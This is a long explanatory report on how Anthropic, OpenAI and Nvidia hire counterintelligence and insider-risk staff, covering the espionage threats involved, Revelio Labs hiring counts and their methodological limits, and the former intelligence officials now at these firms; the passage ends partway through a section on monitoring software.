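# Counterintelligence teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia and the espionage they are meant to stop

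## What does counterintelligence mean inside an AI company?

Counterintelligence is the work of detecting, investigating and disrupting spying by a foreign state or a rival organisation. Intelligence services and police forces have traditionally done it. In the past few years, three American companies have begun to hire people with that background: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Nvidia, which designs the chips that train and run most large AI models.

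Most of what the public knows about this hiring comes from two original news reports. Reuters published the first on 12 November 2026, using counts by Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) retold the Reuters findings for Fortune two days later. The Financial Times published the second, a long article by Patrick McGee and Rafe Rosner-Uddin, on 24 November. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarised it for The Next Web the same day. The Financial Times based its account of each company's plans on an unnamed person familiar with them. The timing was partly due to a scandal, as Jensen Huang had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting an affair with a woman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. China denies any espionage.

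### The government's definition and the companies' practice

In the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2023), counterintelligence means information-gathering and other activities that protect against espionage, sabotage or assassination by or for foreign governments and other foreign parties. A 2013 directive to the intelligence agencies, whose text appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *A Baseline for U.S. Counterintelligence Programs*, goes further and includes efforts to "identify, deceive, exploit, disrupt, or protect against" such activity. Deceiving or exploiting a spy might mean feeding him false documents or persuading him to work for the other side.

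An older presidential order, from December 1981, separated counterintelligence from security, which neither of these does. It defined counterintelligence as protection against foreign spies "but not including personnel, physical, document or communications security programs" (quoted in Poteat, 2017, *Counterintelligence, Homeland Security, and Domestic Intelligence*). On that view, background checks, locks and encrypted telephones are security, while counterintelligence means studying a particular adversary and acting against it.

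A company can do only part of this. It can examine its own networks, devices and buildings, question its staff, withdraw their access, dismiss them, sue them, or call the FBI, but it cannot arrest anyone, tap a private telephone or search a home. It depends largely on the government for anything beyond its own premises. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, his testimony to the House intelligence committee, David Feith said the labs face states with "capabilities and intelligence that no private company can match". He wanted Washington to give them classified warnings and help with investigations and vetting (checks on a person's identity, history, finances and contacts). Military investigators say they already help companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives call the help one-sided, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's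 defenses against tech espionage*.

In another respect, an American company's concern is wider than the government's. The company will want to catch another American firm that steals from it for purely commercial reasons, but the official definitions cover only foreign parties.

Counterintelligence is closely related to three other kinds of protective work. Cybersecurity defends networks and devices against any intruder. Physical security protects people and buildings. Insider-risk work covers the danger that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or damages what they can reach, whether willingly, under pressure or by mistake. Counterintelligence instead starts with the adversary and tries to establish who wants the information, whom they would approach to get it, and whether several odd events belong to one operation.

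A single case can fall under nearly all of these. In October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of planting a listening device in a company conference room. A hidden microphone is a physical security problem that a team watching only network traffic might miss, and an employee who plants one is an insider. According to Ma, the Justice Department also alleges that the engineer was communicating with a member of the Saudi royal family, which, if true, makes the case a counterintelligence matter.

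The companies' own job advertisements show how they divide the work, and none of those discussed here mentions a "counterintelligence team". Anthropic spreads it over at least three groups:

- An Insider Risk Team investigates staff and also monitors outside threats to them. In Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator* advertisement, experience of counterintelligence investigations is something that strong candidates "may also have".
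- A threat intelligence function works inside the cybersecurity department. Threat intelligence is research into who is attacking or may attack an organisation, and how, which staff then turn into warnings and detection rules. The company describes itself in Anthropic's *Security Engineer* advertisement as one of the most interesting targets in the world for states and advanced criminals. The word "counterintelligence" does not occur there.
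- A separate group protects people and facilities. Its intelligence lead, under Anthropic's *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security* advertisement, would follow "nation-state targeting of the AI sector" alongside terrorism, crime and activism.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Its Corporate Security team handles physical safety, according to its *Protective Intelligence & Threat Analyst* advertisement. OpenAI's *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering* describes a Threat Intelligence team that pursues people who try to break into the company's systems or misuse its models. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* assigns the technical side of insider cases to cybersecurity engineers, who supply evidence to the human resources and legal departments. The role closest to a classic counterintelligence officer is probably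 OpenAI's *Senior Global Security Investigator*, based in Washington. That person runs cases lasting many months across "cyber, physical, and human domains", and counterintelligence is the first suitable background listed. Nvidia's *Insider Threat Detection Engineer* advertisement of August 2026 uses the term "insider threat" throughout and never "counterintelligence".

The companies did not use the word "counterintelligence" in the statements that Constantin relays, either. Anthropic told the Financial Times about vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, and OpenAI said that it protects its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance". "Counterintelligence team" is therefore best read as a journalist's and data firm's label for work that the companies spread across several departments. The label is also loose, since one of the vacancies that Reuters cited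 as evidence of demand was for a threat-intelligence engineer at Anthropic, which the company treats as a cybersecurity job.

The work also began before the headlines. Ma cites Revelio counts that go back to 2024 for Anthropic and show both Anthropic and OpenAI hiring more such people in 2026 than in 2025. According to Constantin, OpenAI's global head of corporate security, who previously worked at the FBI, had been in his post since August 2025.

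### State spying, industrial spying and leaks

The type of case a company faces depends on who receives the information and for what purpose. State espionage is spying by or for a government. Feith's example is the Soviet penetration of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb. He thinks the AI labs are more exposed than that programme was, because their employees travel, change jobs, publish research and work with outside contractors.

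Industrial espionage means secretly obtaining a company's confidential information for a competitor's benefit, with or without a state behind it. Fortune reported a purely commercial allegation in November 2023, when Nvidia faced a lawsuit after a senior employee accidentally displayed confidential files from his previous employer, which he had taken with him, during a video meeting. A company that hires from its rivals can acquire their secrets as well as lose its own.

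American law has a separate offence for where the two overlap. Economic espionage is stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agent. In January 2026 a jury convicted Leon Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and ordinary trade-secret theft. According to Feith, Ding stole over 2,000 pages of Google's confidential material on AI while secretly setting up a company in China, so the case involved both a private venture and a benefit to a state.

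A trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Companies therefore have a reason to run security programmes even if they never catch a spy, because an owner who took no such steps may have no trade secret to defend in court.

A leak to the press differs from spying because the victim learns of it, along with everyone else, on the day of publication, whereas a spy usually hopes the victim will never find out. The leaker may also be acting in the public interest. The Financial Times article is a likely example, since its details of "tented spaces" and turnstiles at OpenAI came from an unnamed person, though the company may have approved the conversation. The companies nevertheless give leaks and spying to the same people. OpenAI's *Secure Manufacturing & Stealth Investigator* advertisement lists suspected leaks, dishonest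 suppliers, theft, surveillance and "adversarial collection" (information-gathering by an opponent) among one investigator's duties. Someone whom a data firm counts as a counterintelligence hire could therefore spend much of the year looking for a reporter's source.

### What there is to steal

**Model weights** are the numbers an AI model learns in training, stored as files on servers. Anyone who copies them and has suitable computers can run the model without its maker's permission. Some of the staff who build, test and operate models can access them. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* lists weights, unreleased models, source code and evaluation procedures among the things employees in sensitive roles can access. Feith would extend the defences to data centres, cloud providers and contractors, since a thief might get in through any of them.

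The thief would still need advanced chips and engineers who can make the model work on them. Chips are a real constraint for China. Feith cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei may produce only one to two percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. That shortage would hamper anyone who wanted to offer a stolen model to millions of customers, but it would hamper an intelligence service much less if it only wanted to run a few copies for its own hackers. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without the weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation.

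**Unpublished training methods** are partly in code, internal papers and experiment records, and partly in researchers' heads. A competitor can learn from the failed experiments what not to spend money on. A useful idea can be short enough to pass on over dinner, without a file leaving the network or an alarm going off. The recipient has to supply the computers, data and skilled staff, so a stolen method is worth most to an organisation that already trains large models. Testing also produces secrets. Just Security gives the example of testing, before release, whether a model can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or with cyberattacks. The answers could disclose legally controlled information to whoever runs the test.

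**Chip designs and plans.** Nvidia's August advertisement lists hardware and software designs, source code, AI models and research among the things its insider-threat staff protect. In another advertisement from the summer of 2026, Nvidia asks for familiarity with the specialised software engineers use to produce these designs. OpenAI also has unreleased products and prototypes to protect. It expects its investigator to look at employees, suppliers, shippers and factories, which suggests that many outsiders handle this hardware before launch.

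A complete chip design is of limited use to someone who cannot manufacture the chip. According to Feith, manufacturing requires lithography (printing circuit patterns on silicon), deposition, etching, measurement, packaging, servicing and the know-how to combine them, so he counts TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, and ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, as espionage targets alongside the American chip companies. Product plans, by contrast, are useful immediately, because a competitor who learns what Nvidia will sell in two years, and roughly how fast it will be, can adjust its own plans.

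**Dealings with customers and governments.** Contracts, prices, correspondence and details of how a customer uses a model are ordinary business records that sales, legal and support staff can access. Classified work follows stricter rules. OpenAI has an Industrial Security team for it, and its *Senior Special Programs Security Manager* would oversee work in two categories of US secrets that carry extra limits on access, even for people with a security clearance. A thief can profit from any of this information just by reading it, without chips or factories.

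AI companies may hire some former intelligence officers to win government customers as well as to keep out spies, and counting job titles cannot separate the two purposes. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) links the rush to hire them to contracts from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which it presents as a lifeline for AI companies whose market values are at risk of falling.

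**What executives know.** A chief executive knows about unannounced products, possible acquisitions and negotiating positions, and has private impressions of politicians. Some of this is in messages and calendars, but much of it exists only in memory and conversation, where colleagues, friends, assistants and partners can come across it. Someone who understands the business needs little else to use it, but must act before the plans go out of date. Security staff protect the other assets partly by compartmentation, which limits each person to the rooms, systems and facts that their work requires. This is hard to apply to chief executives, whose work requires a bit of everything. Tuddenham (2026), in *Bodyguards aren't enough*, cites Huang's resignation and the OpenAI microphone to argue that chief executives now need counterintelligence training themselves. No loss has yet been established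 in either case. Nvidia's board opened an investigation but does not think the affair compromised company secrets, and the charges against the OpenAI engineer have not been proven.

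## How many people have the three companies hired?

Revelio's counts for 2026 add up to 71 counterintelligence hires at the three companies, and Anthropic made nearly half of them. The table gives the figures that Reuters compiled and Ma repeated.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 so far | Growth since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 | about 2.4-fold |
| OpenAI | not given | 9 | 22 | about 2.4-fold |
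| Nvidia | not given | not given | 16 | unknown |

The growth figures probably understate the pace, because they compare part of 2026 with the whole of 2025. According to Revelio Labs' *FAQs*, clients normally receive each month's data on the 15th of the following month, so the latest monthly data available when Reuters published on 12 November would have run only to the end of September. Over those nine months, Anthropic's 33 hires would be a rate of 44 a year, about three times its 2025 total, and OpenAI's 22 would be about 29 a year. If Reuters used the weekly or daily updates that Revelio also sells, the yearly rates would be nearer 38 and 25.

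Few of Nvidia's 16 hires can have been a response to the scandal over Huang, because he admitted the affair only days before the Reuters report and recruitment usually takes weeks. Ma nonetheless writes that Nvidia hired them "despite" the scandal.

It is harder to say whether the companies have become more worried about spies. A lab that more than doubled all its hiring would show the same increase without giving espionage higher priority. Ruling that out would require each company's total hiring for the same months, counted in the same way.

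### How Revelio arrives at a number

Revelio gathers its data from public sources, mainly online professional profiles and job advertisements, not from the companies' personnel records. Its collection has more than 1.1 billion profiles, according to *Revelio Labs*, a catalogue entry from WRDS, the Wharton School's research data service.

Revelio Labs' *Methodologies* describes the procedure. Software first matches the different versions of an employer's name to a single company. It then converts each job title into a set of numbers, based on the activities that people and employers list under that title, so that titles for similar work have similar numbers. A clustering program uses these numbers to group titles into occupations, at levels of detail ranging from ten broad categories to about 17,000 distinct roles. To classify an individual, the software also uses the person's skills, earlier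 jobs and professional connections. Clients can order custom categories, which is probably how Revelio produced the counterintelligence figures.

Someone had to decide which jobs count as counterintelligence, and the published accounts of the figures do not list the job titles that were included. The choice matters a lot because the companies rarely use the word themselves. A threat-intelligence engineer, an insider-risk investigator and an analyst who watches for threats to travelling executives could each be counted or left out. The software could also misclassify people because of their earlier jobs. For example, it might classify a former FBI agent with a vague title such as "manager" as an investigator even if she now works on government contracts.

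With numbers this small, a few such decisions change the result. If OpenAI hired twelve people in 2025 and Revelio missed three of them, the growth would be 1.8-fold, not 2.4-fold.

Some people have no profile at all. Revelio Labs' *Revelio Public Labor Statistics* estimates that the firm's American profiles cover two thirds of everyone in work. The firm uses weights to correct for the gap, so if 90 percent of American engineers have a profile, each one it finds counts as 1.1 people. But the weights depend on occupation and country, so they would not correct for former intelligence officers in particular, many of whom may prefer to have no profile or a very short one. Weighting also produces decimals, so it is unclear whether the published 33, 22 and 16 are rounded estimates or unweighted counts.

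People are also slow to update their profiles after changing jobs. Revelio Labs uses past delays to predict how many new hires have yet to update theirs, so any figure for recent months may be partly a forecast.

### Hires, vacancies and staff

Accounts of the Reuters report describe the numbers differently. Ma writes that Anthropic "has hired 33 employees" and that Nvidia "hired 16 people". Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives the same numbers for Anthropic and OpenAI but describes them as *zhaopin*, a word that can mean recruiting someone or advertising a post. Elsewhere, the article refers to a surge in "posts".

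The distinction matters because one advertisement can lead to several hires or to none. Revelio warns of "ghost" postings, which an employer never intends to fill, and uses past patterns to predict how many hires an advertisement will produce. Ma's wording is more explicit than Huxiu's, and Huxiu is generally less precise. Its summary dates Anthropic's nine to 2023, while its main text agrees with Ma on 2024. The figures therefore probably refer to people hired.

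Even on that reading, 71 is the number of people who arrived in part of one year, not the number who work there. Revelio Labs calculates headcount by adding arrivals to the previous month's figure and subtracting departures, but the published counts cover only arrivals. Anthropic's three years add up to 56, which would be its total staff in this field only if nobody did the work before 2024 and nobody has left since.

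Revelio's data can also miss investigators who work for outside contractors. It includes temporary and contract workers, but it assigns people to the employer named on their profile, and an investigator employed by a security consultancy would normally name the consultancy. An AI company that relied on consultancies for much of its protection would therefore look less active than it was.

The direction of change is more reliable than the figure for either year. If Revelio used the same definition each year, many of its errors will affect 2025 and 2026 alike and largely cancel out in the ratio between them. This would not hold if companies had changed the job titles they use, for instance from "security" to "threat intelligence".

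### What is known about Nvidia's 16

Nvidia's figure is the least informative of the three. Without a count for 2025, it is impossible to tell whether 16 is an increase, and no published source gives the names, titles or departments of these people.

In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) inferred the leading AI labs' plans from their open vacancies. An advertisement for an engineer who works on camera image processing, for example, suggests a device with a camera. The same approach reveals little about Nvidia's counterintelligence work. Its August advertisement for an insider-threat engineer shows that it was recruiting in the field, but one vacancy cannot account for 16 people. Foreign intelligence services can also read these advertisements, which gives any company a reason to keep them vague or fill sensitive posts privately.

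Nvidia's better-known security recruitment in 2026 was for a team to evaluate AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). dev.ua's *Nvidia creates new AI security team, betting on open models* lists vacancies for a founding technical lead, a security research engineer, a model evaluation engineer and a senior manager. The Next Web's *Nvidia is building an AI safety team* says Nvidia has a commercial motive, because businesses will not let agents into their systems until they trust them, and wider use of AI sells more chips. These jobs do not concern spies, though a broad search for "security" jobs at Nvidia would include them.

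### Pay

Most of the counterintelligence jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year, according to the Revelio data in Ma. That range may be partly an estimate, because when Revelio Labs has no salary for a position, it predicts one with a model built from visa applications, self-reported pay and job advertisements.

The salaries in the companies' own advertisements fall within that range. OpenAI offers its senior global security investigator a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000, plus shares and a bonus, according to Huxiu, and Anthropic offers its threat-intelligence engineer $320,000 to $405,000. Huxiu also found an OpenAI advertisement from early 2024 for an insider-risk investigator at $140,000 to $275,000. OpenAI's current maximum salary is about 80 percent higher, but much of the difference probably reflects seniority, since the current job requires eight years' experience and the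 2024 job required three.

Huxiu reports that top corporate security chiefs earn far more, between $1 million and $4 million a year including shares. It does not say that anyone at these three companies earns that much.

At $200,000 to $500,000 each, 71 people would cost $14.2 million to $35.5 million a year. This illustrative range excludes shares, bonuses, software and everyone hired before 2026, and it counts all 71 as real hires who work a full year. The same calculation gives $3.2 million to $8 million for Nvidia's 16. Nvidia spent nearly $4 million on Huang's personal security in its 2026 financial year, according to Huxiu, which is about as much as the lower estimate for its new counterintelligence staff.

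### Is there a shortage of recruits?

The claim that suitable people are scarce comes mainly from Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent. He told Reuters that AI companies had "snapped up a lot of security talent" and that "demand outstrips the supply of people with relevant experience". His work gives him a view of the market, and he may well be right. But he is also president of Insite Risk Management, a security consultancy, and a company that believes it cannot recruit its own experts has more reason to hire a consultant. Huxiu strengthens his remark to say that OpenAI and Anthropic still cannot find people at these salaries. The words Ma quotes do not go that far, and the two labs' 55 hires this year are evidence against it.

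DiMolfetta's *Now accepting applications — for classified intel* describes waves of federal layoffs that put thousands of government employees and contractors out of work, often from specialised national-security fields. Foreign intelligence services have been approaching them with offers of work, which would be harder if they all had well-paid jobs waiting in Silicon Valley.

But most of those people would not meet the requirements in the advertisements. According to Huxiu, OpenAI's senior investigator needs a US security clearance, the eight years' experience and the ability to write complex searches of security logs. Anthropic's threat-intelligence engineer must know a particular state hacking group or advanced criminal group in depth and write software good enough for daily use. Someone who spent twenty years recruiting agents abroad may have none of these technical skills, and a good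 programmer may never have worked on a spy case, so there could plausibly be a shortage of people with both backgrounds even while many former officials are looking for work.

The AI companies also compete with technology start-ups for former intelligence officers. Bloomberg Government's *Tech-Savvy Spies Step Out of the Shadows and Into the Boardroom* (2026) describes recently retired CIA officers who have moved into such start-ups. One of them, Brian Carbaugh, now runs Andesite, a data analytics company in Virginia. President Trump's plan to raise defence spending by roughly half, to $1.5 trillion, would put more money into these businesses.

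The Dutch chip company ASML was also looking for an intelligence officer, based in Taiwan, when Reuters published its report, and it has been under pressure in the Netherlands to do more. James (2026) reports, in *Dutch chip sector at very high risk of Chinese interference*, that a government-funded study by The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies rated the Dutch chip industry at very high risk of Chinese interference, above shipping and aerospace. The study called for stricter vetting at sites like ASML's. There is no Revelio count for ASML, so we can't tell whether it has more or fewer such staff than the American companies.

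Better evidence of a shortage would be how long these vacancies stay open, how often candidates turn the companies down, and whether pay for the same job is rising, but none of that is public. High salaries alone are weak evidence of a shortage, because AI companies pay many of their technical staff very well.

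## Which intelligence agencies do the recruits and advisers come from?

The former officials whose names are public come mainly from the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA). The FBI investigates federal crimes and is mainly responsible for catching foreign spies inside the United States. The CIA gathers intelligence abroad, largely by persuading people to pass it secrets. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks.

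These people have very different powers depending on their roles, though news reports tend to list them together. A senior employee in a security department can open an investigation or have someone's access withdrawn. A company director votes on major decisions and can demand answers from management but does not run cases, and an adviser can only give advice. Between them, Ma and Constantin name five former officials at the AI companies, only one of whom is an employee.

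| Person | Former post | Present role | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristedes Mahairas | Head of the FBI's special operations and cyber division in New York | Employee: OpenAI's global head of corporate security | August 2025 |
| Paul Nakasone | Director of the NSA and head of US Cyber Command | Director: member of OpenAI's board | June 2024 |
| David Cohen | Deputy director of the CIA | Adviser: Anthropic's national security council | August 2025 |
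| Dave Luber | Director of cybersecurity at the NSA | Adviser: the same council | August 2025 |
| Roy Blunt | US senator and member of the Senate intelligence committee | Adviser: the same council | August 2025 |

### Employees

Mahairas was a New York police officer before he joined the FBI in 1996, according to *Aristedes Mahairas*, a biography from AIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers. He represented the FBI in Athens, supervised agents on a terrorism task force, ran a section of the counterterrorism division and took over the New York cyber division in 2015. A second biography, *About Aristedes Mahairas*, adds that he worked undercover early on and led five teams with 130 investigators and analysts.

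Most of that was counterterrorism and cyber work rather than counterintelligence, though he was also chief of staff to the head of the FBI's National Security Branch, which covers both counterterrorism and counterintelligence. Constantin says he served in the FBI for nearly 24 years, so he must have left around 2020, about five years before OpenAI hired him. His department at OpenAI, which handles physical safety, also works with outside agencies, according to OpenAI's job ad *Corporate Security Operations Manager, Mountain View*.

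OpenAI had hired former FBI staff before Mahairas arrived. A man who had been an FBI supervisory special agent for more than 20 years became its vice-president of corporate security in 2023, according to The Org's *Patrick G*, an entry in an online staff directory. He had left the FBI by 2011 and then worked in security at LinkedIn, Lending Club and Twitter. The Org's *Mark J* describes a similar career for a director of corporate security at OpenAI, who went from the FBI to Twitter and then ran his own consultancy. Technology companies were evidently recruiting FBI agents to run their security well before AI model theft by spies became a major concern.

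Much less is known about the recruits from the CIA. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI has hired from the agency, but Constantin's summary of the article gives no names, numbers or former jobs. Their former jobs matter because the CIA employs analysts, programmers, lawyers and security guards as well as the officers who recruit foreign sources, and only some would know much about catching spies.

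Anthropic, too, has hired former intelligence officials for "internal risk" jobs that involve monitoring its employees, according to the Financial Times. Constantin says only that they came from the "intelligence community", meaning the federal intelligence agencies, so they could have worked for the CIA, the NSA, part of the FBI or one of the less famous military agencies. Anthropic gave investors a reason for wanting such staff in the filing before its stock market listing. It wrote that people using false identities had applied for jobs there, and that states or competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. Companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk in such filings, but Anthropic said the false applications had already happened.

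Which agencies Nvidia's recruits came from is unknown, since neither Ma nor Constantin names any of its security staff.

Some of the people in charge of protecting OpenAI's secrets are not former agents. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, came to the company after more than ten years at Palantir, a data analysis company, according to SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO*. Thibault Sottiaux, an executive who oversees product development, recently took charge of an effort to secure the company's internal systems. In August 2026 he moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to that work, according to a single unnamed source in *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters article published by AsiaOne.

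That effort may matter more than any of the famous appointments, because changing who can open which files takes engineering skills that a career at the FBI does not teach. Former employees complained that anyone with access to OpenAI's main code repository could see the details of projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work, including the model weights, elsewhere under strict controls.

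### Directors and advisers

Nakasone is the most senior former intelligence official at any of the three companies. President Trump chose him in 2018 to lead both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's organisation for operations on computer networks, and he retired in February 2024, according to Fortune (2024). He joined OpenAI's board four months later.

OpenAI (2024) gave two reasons for appointing Nakasone. The first was its own security, including the protection of its training supercomputers, model weights and customers' data. The second was to learn how AI could help institutions such as hospitals, schools and banks detect and respond to cyberattacks, which is also a potential business for OpenAI. Nakasone joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which makes recommendations to the full board on critical decisions. He can therefore press management to spend more on protection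 and object if it does not. The announcement does not give him a role in investigating individual employees.

Anthropic's advisers have less authority and a different purpose. The company announced its eleven-member National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council on 27 August 2025. Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors* describes the members' careers in full. Cohen was also the Treasury official responsible for terrorism and financial intelligence. Luber spent 38 years in government, much of it working on state hacking, and was executive director of Cyber Command. Blunt is on the board of Nightwing, a cybersecurity company.

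Only three of the eleven have held senior posts in intelligence agencies. The third is Christopher Fonzone, who was general counsel to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the agencies. The others include a second former senator, Jon Tester, who chaired the subcommittee that oversees defence spending, a former acting defence secretary, and two former heads of the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons. Most of these people would be of little use to a company trying to catch spies among its staff, but very useful in helping it understand how the government buys and uses technology.

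Anthropic's explanation of the council supports this. The company said the council would help it find valuable government uses for AI in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research, deepen its partnerships with the public sector and develop standards for responsible use. It did not list protecting its own secrets. It also planned to enlarge the council as its partnerships with public institutions grew, according to New India Abroad. Ma mentions Cohen and Luber directly after Anthropic's counterintelligence hires, which makes them look like part of the same effort. Luber could advise Anthropic on state hackers if asked, but the company did not announce that as part of his role.

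### Which skills carry over

Former FBI agents mainly contribute skill in **running investigations**. An experienced agent knows how to conduct an interview, preserve evidence so that a court will accept it, and keep a case secret for months. Those skills suit the long cases that OpenAI's senior global security investigator would lead. Former agents also know what the FBI needs from a company before it opens its own case, though they no longer have the legal powers of serving agents.

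**A former CIA officer might know how spies recruit their sources**, if he did that kind of work. Someone who has spent years looking for people with debts or grievances, and winning their trust, should be quicker to notice when a stranger tries the same on an engineer. But according to the law firm Steptoe, Roman Rozhavsky, who leads the FBI's counterintelligence division, has said that online approaches have largely replaced the tactics familiar from spy films. An officer who retired ten years ago may understand the psychology of recruitment better than the current methods.

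Some NSA staff specialise in **particular hacking groups**, following a foreign unit's tools, targets and habits for years. A company can use that knowledge to guess which of its systems the group would attack and what traces it would leave. Former officials must still keep classified information secret, so they can apply their general judgement but cannot share the agency's files. Their knowledge also goes out of date when the hackers change their tools.

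All of them also bring contacts. A security chief who can call a former colleague at the FBI may get a quicker answer about a suspicious employee, and could also use that connection to discuss a contract.

### Are the companies buying protection or influence?

Intelligence Online reported in November 2026 that AI companies were poaching former agency chiefs more quickly because such people can secure public contracts and reassure the administration. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University in Washington, made a similar point about OpenAI. He told Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, that he saw a trend of hiring significant officials to strengthen the company's relationship and business with government agencies.

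Lee was talking about Dan Driscoll, who left his post as Army secretary in September 2026 and joined OpenAI two months later as senior counselor for national security modernization. OpenAI said he would advise its public and private partners on using AI responsibly to improve security. Lee thought the appointment could raise concerns about conflicts of interest. That concern is understandable because Driscoll had pushed the Pentagon to buy commercial software instead of ordering its own, and he now works for a company that sells it. But he is not a counterintelligence recruit, so his appointment does little to explain why OpenAI hires investigators.

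There is also a strong case that Anthropic's council is meant to gain influence. The company signed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon the month before it announced the members. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* called the council Anthropic's way of "locking in its place" in the national security sector. Anthropic describes the council more politely, but its description does not really contradict this. The company also openly employs former officials to work on government business. Joel Meyer, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security, heads its work with civilian federal agencies, according to *Advisory Board*, a page from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

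Influence is a much weaker explanation for hiring the investigators, who read security logs and interview engineers about missing files and so have few opportunities to sell anything to the Pentagon. The time between jobs also suggests this. Nakasone and Driscoll joined OpenAI within four months of leaving government, when their contacts were still in office. Mahairas had been out of the FBI for about five years, and the vice-president who joined in 2023 had been out for at least twelve. A company that wanted access would probably choose people who had left more recently. Four careers are too few to prove this, but they fit the idea that OpenAI wants its security managers for their experience, and its famous recruits at least partly for their standing in Washington.

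Some jobs serve both security and government work. OpenAI's corporate security team, which Mahairas leads, also recruits people to build and manage secure facilities for work with the government, according to OpenAI's *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO, Washington DC* advertisement. Keeping spies out of these facilities is a security task, but OpenAI needs them only for its government work. Lawfare's *Alex Iftimie* lists Iftimie as an associate general counsel at OpenAI and a former national security official at the Justice Department. His background would help with either a criminal referral or a government contract.

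A separate objection is that the companies and the spy agencies are becoming too close, whatever the reason for each appointment. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes an "intimate relationship" between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, based on records that The Intercept sued to obtain. The intelligence agencies have also gained more say over AI. The NSA has a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing new models and wants access to all of them, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In October 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, took over AI policy at the White House, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

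A company may find it harder to refuse an agency's request when its own directors and security managers used to work there, and the public would probably never hear of the request. Nakasone, a former NSA director, told Otto (2026), in *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*, that the agency's reported reorganisation was probably necessary to meet faster cyberthreats and competition in AI. He is entitled to that opinion, but he also sits on the board of a company with a large interest in how the NSA deals with AI.

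The closeness that critics object to is also useful for security. To warn a lab about a particular spy, the government needs someone there whom it trusts with the information, and former officials are the obvious candidates. A lab could reduce the risk by keeping the people who receive such warnings away from those who negotiate contracts. OpenAI did not mention any such separation when it announced Nakasone's appointment, nor did Anthropic when it announced its advisory council.

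## What do these teams do day to day?

Job advertisements from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that most of the work consists of reading logs, checking records and interviewing colleagues. The companies rarely discuss individual investigations, so these advertisements are the fullest public account of what their security staff do. However, they describe only what a company intends. It may never fill a post or may change the job once somebody starts, and a capable investigator may work for years without catching anyone.

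Six of the advertisements cover most of the work.

| Company | Job | Main task | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Senior global security investigator | Lead long cases involving staff, outsiders or suppliers | Logs, devices, access records, interviews |
| OpenAI | Insider-threat detection engineer | Write the rules that raise alerts | Activity on computers and cloud systems |
| OpenAI | Technical threat investigator | Track hackers who attack the company or misuse its models | Records of model use, outside data on hackers |
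| OpenAI | Secure-manufacturing investigator | Protect unreleased hardware | Shipping, purchasing, factory and door records |
| Anthropic | Insider risk investigator | Investigate staff and outside threats to them | Logs, interviews, public sources |
| Anthropic | Threat-intelligence engineer | Track state and criminal hackers | Malicious software, attackers' servers, company logs |

Anthropic has changed how it describes the purpose of its Insider Risk Team. In 2025 it wanted an investigator to protect its "IP and trade secrets". Its 2026 job posting, *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical & Human Intelligence*, instead lists "our people, our data, and our infrastructure". The person hired in 2025 would have used forensic software to recover files and messages from phones and computers, and helped build an in-house capability for this work. The 2026 posting has more about interviews and outside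 threats to employees.

Anthropic may have used the broader wording because it had begun to worry about threats to engineers or sabotage of data centres, neither of which is trade secret theft. Or it may have already found its forensics specialist and been filling a different job on the same team.

A later 2026 version of the job listing asked for five to eight years of experience instead of at least eight, and listed sorting through automated alerts as the first duty. Anthropic also asked for at least one or two years in the private sector, which would count against anyone applying straight from the FBI or CIA. The company may have had enough senior investigators by then and needed people to handle a growing number of alerts.

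### The software that raises an alert

Investigators at both companies need to know three kinds of monitoring software, usually known by their initials. Huxiu explains all three in plain language.

A security information and event management (SIEM) system gathers security logs from across the company in one place. A log is a computer's automatic record of events, such as somebody signing in or opening a file. Without this system, an investigator would have to request records separately from the people who run the laptops, the email and the office doors, then line up the times by hand.

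Data-loss prevention (DLP) software monitors for sensitive data leaving the company. It might detect someone emailing a confidential document to a private account or copying it to a memory stick, and either block the transfer or record it. It can't detect an engineer photographing the screen with her own phone.

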